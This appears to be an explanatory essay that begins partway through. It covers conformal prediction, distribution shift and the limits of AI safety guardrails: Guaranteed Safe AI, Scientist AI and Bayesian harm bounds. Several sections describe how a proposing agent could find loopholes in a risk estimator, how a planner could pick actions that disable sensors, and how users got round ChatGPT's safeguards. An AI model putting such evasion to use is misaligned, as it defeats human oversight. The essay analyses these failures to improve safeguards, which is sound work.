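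Wu and colleagues found overconfidence in scientific forecasting. Unfamiliarity may not explain it, since GPT-5.4 did barely better on advances from before its training cutoff. Asking a model the same question again is a poor check, because models often repeat their errors.

A model's internal probabilities can be just as misleading. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar examples passed. More than 95% of examples from another set of sentence pairs also passed, but that set poses the same task as the training data, so high confidence there may be partly justified. A set about questions and answers poses a different task, yet more than 92% of its examples passed too, so BART's confidence gave almost no sign that the task had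 changed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee for any model, even a bad one. Suppose a developer holds back 99 cases from training, measures the model's error on each and finds that the 90th smallest error is 0.2 metres. For a new case, the developer reports the model's prediction plus or minus 0.2 metres. This range has at least a 90% probability of containing the true outcome.

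The proof relies on the 99 cases and the new one being exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. This is true if they are all independent draws from the same distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so there is a 90% chance that it is among the smallest 90. In general, if α is the acceptable rate of misses and C(X) the reported range, then

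$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

This is an average over all cases, so the range could fail every time for a kind of case that makes up less than 10% of the total.

The guarantee does not hold when the new case comes from a different distribution. A model that had learned the capped rule might have errors below 0.2 metres on 99 balls at speeds from 1 to 4. For a ball at speed 6, it would predict a distance of 4 metres after one second, plus or minus 0.2, but the ball would travel 6 metres.

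A weighted version, introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), can correct for some changes. It gives each held-back case a weight equal to the probability of its inputs among the new cases divided by their probability in the original data:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

For the language model in the earlier example, the share of hard questions rises from one-sixth to one-half, so each hard question gets a weight of 3. The share of easy questions falls from five-sixths to one-half, so each easy question gets a weight of 0.6. The weighted errors then reflect the new mix.

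This weighting restores the guarantee if we know the weights and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Developers can estimate the weights from a sample of new inputs, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Weighting also makes the data less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule for calculating the effective number of cases. Under this rule, 600 held-back questions with these weights count as only about 333 unweighted ones.

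The new cases must also lie within the support of the original data, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. If no held-back ball moved faster than 4 metres per second, there are no fast balls to weight more heavily. The method also gives the new case a weight and treats its error as infinite. The rarer that case is in the original data, the larger its weight, and once the weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% range becomes infinitely wide. That is a valid warning, but it requires knowing how rare the case is, which the detectors were meant to determine.

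The standard weighted version also assumes that the choice of new cases doesn't depend on the original data. A robot's planner breaks this assumption when it searches for actions with good predicted results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses extensions that allow this kind of feedback, including an earlier one limited to a single round.

### Familiar inputs under a changed rule

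Most of these warnings depend on how unusual the input looks, but an unusual input doesn't always lead to a bad prediction. A detector might flag a blue ball at speed 4 because only red balls moved that fast in the training data, even though the model predicts the ball's motion correctly.

Interventions cause the opposite problem. If someone turns a barometer's needle by hand to a reading that often precedes rain, the reading looks ordinary, so a detector has no basis for flagging it. Models trained on the same weather records will probably all predict rain. In the hospital example, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate of treated patients from 58% to 70%. The patients and the treatment would be familiar, so no reweighting based on who received treatment would correct the 58%.

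A model can be well calibrated about uncertainty within its data, such as how often treated patients recover, and still have no estimate of the chance that the rule it learned no longer applies. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal such a change. Suppose a model gives ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, and 8 of the next 20 outcomes fall outside them. If the old rule still held and the misses were independent, the chance of a result at least this bad would be about 1 in 2,400. Weather forecasters could notice such a change within weeks, but for a policy that a country will try only once, the evidence would arrive after the decision.

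## How far safety decisions can rest on these predictions

AI safety researchers face many one-off decisions of this kind, because nobody can measure how often an AI system would cause a disaster by letting it happen repeatedly. Some propose using a predictor to forecast the consequences of an AI's advice or actions. Three prominent proposals depend, to different degrees, on the predictor being right about cases unlike its training data.

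### Asking about worlds that do not exist

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, develops the idea behind Jermyn's imagined textbook. It treats a language model as predicting what a set of "cameras" would record. The cameras are the whole process that turns events into internet text and then into training data. The prompt supplies part of what the cameras recorded, and the model predicts what else they would record. For example, one could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for a report of the results a year later. Hubinger and colleagues think the best use would be to predict people doing difficult work in a world without AI.

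This proposal depends most on generalisation, since the training distribution may give almost no probability to the world described in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model could have "arbitrary behavior off-distribution" if all we know is that its developers trained it to predict. They therefore also assume that the model infers the hidden facts that would explain an observation and predicts from those. They are unsure whether a model trained only on the past would do this for future dates.

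Even such a model would base its answer on the explanation it rated most likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of telling a model that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. He grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with more information might infer an earthquake instead. Someone who asks about a world without AI research can't easily check which explanation the model's answer is based on.

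The proposal also fits today's leading models less well than it fits a pure text predictor, because developers now reward those models for good answers after initial training. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether a model trained on human feedback would still behave like a predictor.

### Checking actions against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI's actions before it takes them. A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the action meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

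Such a proof applies only to the world as modelled. Suppose a window stands 5 metres from a ball, and the world model contains the capped rule from the earlier example. The verifier could correctly prove from this model that a ball rolled at 6 metres per second won't reach the window within a second. If the cap doesn't apply to the real ball, the ball will reach the window within that second and break it.

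Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as the video models that stand in for real robots, is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect in novel situations". To address this, they suggest spreading belief over many possible models, which is also the basis of Bengio's work.

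A small error in the world model can undo a long proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. The error rate also has to hold in the situations the AI's plan would create, which may be very different from those in the data.

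The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this approach. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway.

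The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. This requires much less generalisation, because the code of a piece of software specifies exactly which rules it follows. A verifier can use a firewall's code to check how it would handle inputs that nobody has ever sent it, but no such code exists for a city or an economy.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio introduced the Scientist AI design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. Scientist AI would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of another AI proposing to install a software patch. Scientist AI would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and a separate program would then block the patch if the risk exceeded a preset threshold.

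The training data would distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". A user could then ask the predictor what is true, whereas an ordinary language model predicts what people would write. Training would also never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden harmful goals. Causing serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and nothing in the training would encourage that coordination.

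Their argument addresses dishonesty much more than ignorance. They define safety relative to the probabilities that ideal reasoning would assign given the training data, and those probabilities may differ from the truth. They write that whether the data reveal the relevant dangers is "a separate, credible question". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise states that the argument depends on assumptions and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

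Bengio and Richardson's team also assume that every future event has the same causal mechanism as some past event. This is reasonable if the laws of nature don't change, but the data may still not show what the mechanism is, as with the two rules for the rolling ball.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave two reasons for optimism. A model that learns causes should generalise better, since causes stay the same when the data change. And where the data are too thin, the model should give a probability far from 0 or 1. A guardrail needs that second property, but it is a goal of the training more than a demonstrated result. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that a trained predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when tested in new conditions.

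According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version would probably not meet the conditions of the mathematical guarantees, but he expected it to be useful anyway.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses ignorance more directly, by asking how to limit the risk of an action when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is true. It assumes that one of the theories is correct. Averaging the theories' risk estimates can understate the risk, because most of the theories may put it too low. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

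Taking the highest estimate from every conceivable theory would rule out every action, so the method considers only plausible theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities. Suppose they come out as follows:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
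|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that blocks risks above 1% would allow the action. If C is true, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm.

The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, it keeps A and B, drops C and puts the risk at 2%. With α at 0.4%, it keeps all three and puts the risk at 60%.

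Write $i^*$ for the true theory, $P(i^*)$ for its prior and $I^\alpha$ for the theories that the guardrail keeps. If α is less than $\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every action at every time:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and we want the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.5%. The guardrail in the table would then have to take C into account.

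The proof assumes that the true theory generates the data, so 1 divided by that theory's posterior never rises on average. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory stays at or above $\delta P(i^*)$, which is more than α. In that case, the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

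### Why the true theory needs some prior weight

This result can hold even in situations unlike the training data, where the data cannot determine which theory is right. Data from slow balls does not change the relative weights of the capped and uncapped rules. A cautious guardrail that keeps both rules would block rolling a ball towards the window at 6 metres per second, whichever rule is true.

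But the guardrail's list of theories must include the true one. A theory left off the list has a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, its probability stays at zero however well it fits the data. If the list contained only capped rules, more data on slow balls would make the guardrail more confident without making it any safer.

A tiny prior causes a different problem, overcaution. In Solomonoff's scheme, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α must be smaller still. The guardrail would then keep a huge number of strange theories, probably including some under which ordinary actions are disastrous. More data would not remove those that agree with everything observed so far. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

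The 2024 paper also proves a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. With enough data, a guardrail can rely on the single theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. But this result assumes that no two theories predict the same distribution of data, which excludes cases like the two ball rules. It also doesn't include a bound on how much data is enough.

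Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options. The rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail started by giving each of the 1,024 possible patterns a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.005%. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the patterns.

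The guarantee therefore had a substantial downside even in a world with only 1,024 possibilities, all of them on the list. The total risk can also be high even when the risk of each action is limited. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%, even when the guardrail's estimate of each risk is exact.

### Choosing the action with the best prediction

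Using predictions to choose an action makes errors more dangerous than in passive forecasting. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and a model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed, mean-zero error. If someone picks an action before seeing the scores, its score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if a program picks the action with the highest score, that score is almost certainly too high, because the program is selecting for errors that raise the score.

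| Number of actions scored | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

Search is also more likely to pick unfamiliar actions, because the model's errors on them tend to be larger. Suppose all 1,000 actions are still equally good, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 990 familiar actions and 5 for 10 unfamiliar ones. The highest-scoring action is then unfamiliar about 95% of the time, and its score is on average about 7.7 too high. A model could therefore have a small average error over all 1,000 actions and a large error on the one the search picks.

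A guardrail that blocks harmful actions faces the same problem if an AI can keep proposing new ones. If the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions, independently each time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 harmful proposals gets through. Repeated attempts helped in mathematics because a reliable checker discarded the failures, but this guardrail is unreliable, so each attempt is another chance for a harmful action to be approved. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the AI proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

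In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposed training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour actions the guardrail is uncertain about. He called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. Training the two together should help if the guardrail is highly uncertain where its errors are large. It wouldn't help with confident errors, and it isn't possible when the guardrail has to check another company's AI.

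A search can also find actions that look good only in the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a planner that always picks the action predicted to make the most people happy. If the predictor predicts only what cameras will show, the planner could choose an action that makes people look happy on camera without making them happy. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the data equally well while the sensors work, but they make different predictions about an action that disables the sensors. The cautious guardrail in the 2024 paper could keep both theories and refuse such an action, if tampering is harm under the true theory.

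### What a clean test record shows

Developers could test a guardrail or a planner many times before relying on it. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This formula gives the earlier figure of 3,000 accident-free attempts for a failure rate below 0.1%. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in 10 million uses would take about 30 million attempts without one.

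Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conclusion might stop being true if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them.

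The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose the system always fails in a situation that occurs in one case in 10,000. Then 3,000 trials would have a 74% chance of including no such case. If the system's use later changed so that the situation arose one time in ten, the failure rate would be 10%, 100 times the 0.1% bound that the tests seemed to establish. A planner that searches for unusual actions could cause such a change by itself.

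People who try to make a system fail can find problems that random trials miss, but if they find none, it is hard to estimate how likely the system is to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

### Safeguards and what they assume

Each of the main safeguards replaces the assumption that a model generalises with some other assumption.

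| Safeguard | What has to be true | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model only within a tested range | The range covers everything that affects the outcome | An unrecorded cause changes |
| Check against an independent physical model | Its equations apply, and it makes different mistakes | Human behaviour |
| Penalise uncertain predictions | The model is less certain where its errors are larger | Confident mistakes |
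| Start with small trials | Problems appear early and at small scale | Delayed or irreversible harm |

**A tested range** is the simplest of these. A developer who had tested the model on balls moving at up to 4 metres per second would not use it at 6. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing such limits into the safety specification, so that the verifier must also prove that the system stays where its world model is accurate. Ammann wants software to keep checking, while the system is running, whether new observations fit the model. But a range can only include quantities that somebody measures, and the hospital's records left out severity.

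An independent physical model can be used to check a generative model's predictions, as physics-based forecasts are for record winds. If two models each miss one danger in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If they share half their misses, both will miss one in 200. A model built from equations is more likely than a second network trained on the same data to make different mistakes. However, it may start from the same faulty measurements, and nobody has equations that predict how a population will react to a new policy with comparable accuracy.

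A penalty for uncertainty can reverse the bias towards unfamiliar actions. In the example with 990 familiar actions and 10 unfamiliar ones, if the program subtracts three times the standard deviation of the error from each score, an unfamiliar action wins only about 1% of the time. But if the model wrongly estimates a standard deviation of 1 for every action, the penalty is the same for each and an unfamiliar action still wins 95% of the time. The cautious choice among theories is a more principled penalty, but it fails in a similar way if the true theory is not among them.

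**Staged trials** assume the least about the model, because each stage produces new data. Someone could roll the ball at 4.2 metres per second before trying 6. If there were a cap at 4, the prediction from speed × time would be wrong by only 0.2 metres, compared with 2 metres at the higher speed. Staged trials work less well when a system changes abruptly or when effects depend on scale. A housing subsidy could raise national construction costs if every town offered it, even if a trial in one town left them unchanged. And there is no small trial for an action that could cause an irreversible disaster the first time.

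A combination of these safeguards is stronger when they depend on different assumptions. For example, a physical model could set the limits for a staged trial, with a person ready to stop it if the results depart from both models' predictions. Combining a tested range with an uncertainty penalty would add much less protection if both relied on the same network's estimate of what is familiar.

### Compared with experts and hand-built models

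Defenders of these proposals reply that every approach to safety has to extrapolate. An engineer who approves a new bridge and an economist who advises on a new tax both make predictions about something that doesn't exist yet. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. On this argument, an AI prediction should be compared with the human judgement or hand-built simulator that people would otherwise use.

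Hand-built models sometimes fail badly, as the epidemic model's forecasts and ECMWF's many false alarms about extreme heat showed. Refusing to use an AI prediction can also be more dangerous than using it, if the alternative is a worse prediction or none.

The history of engineering shows that theory can make extrapolation much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is stronger support for using explicit, well-tested theories than for using a learned model whose rules nobody can read, because an engineer working from a theory can often identify which assumption would fail under a heavier load but can't do so with a black-box simulator.

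Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker can correct mistakes along the way and needs only one plan to work, while a guardrail's predictions have to be right about every plan before the plan begins. The AI systems that mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games learned the rules by observing the results of their moves, so they didn't need an accurate model at the start.

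Comparing models with experts still makes sense for many decisions, but the comparison has to reflect how people will use the predictions. In forecasting contests, the best bots are now about level with professionals, but both can read the news, and their forecasts don't determine which questions come up. To compare them as safety checks, researchers could give an expert panel, a hand-built simulator and a learned model the same set of unfamiliar plans. They should also use a search program to look for plans that each one wrongly approves. An expert may make more mistakes per plan than a model but still approve fewer dangerous plans if the expert reviews ten a week and the model scores a million.
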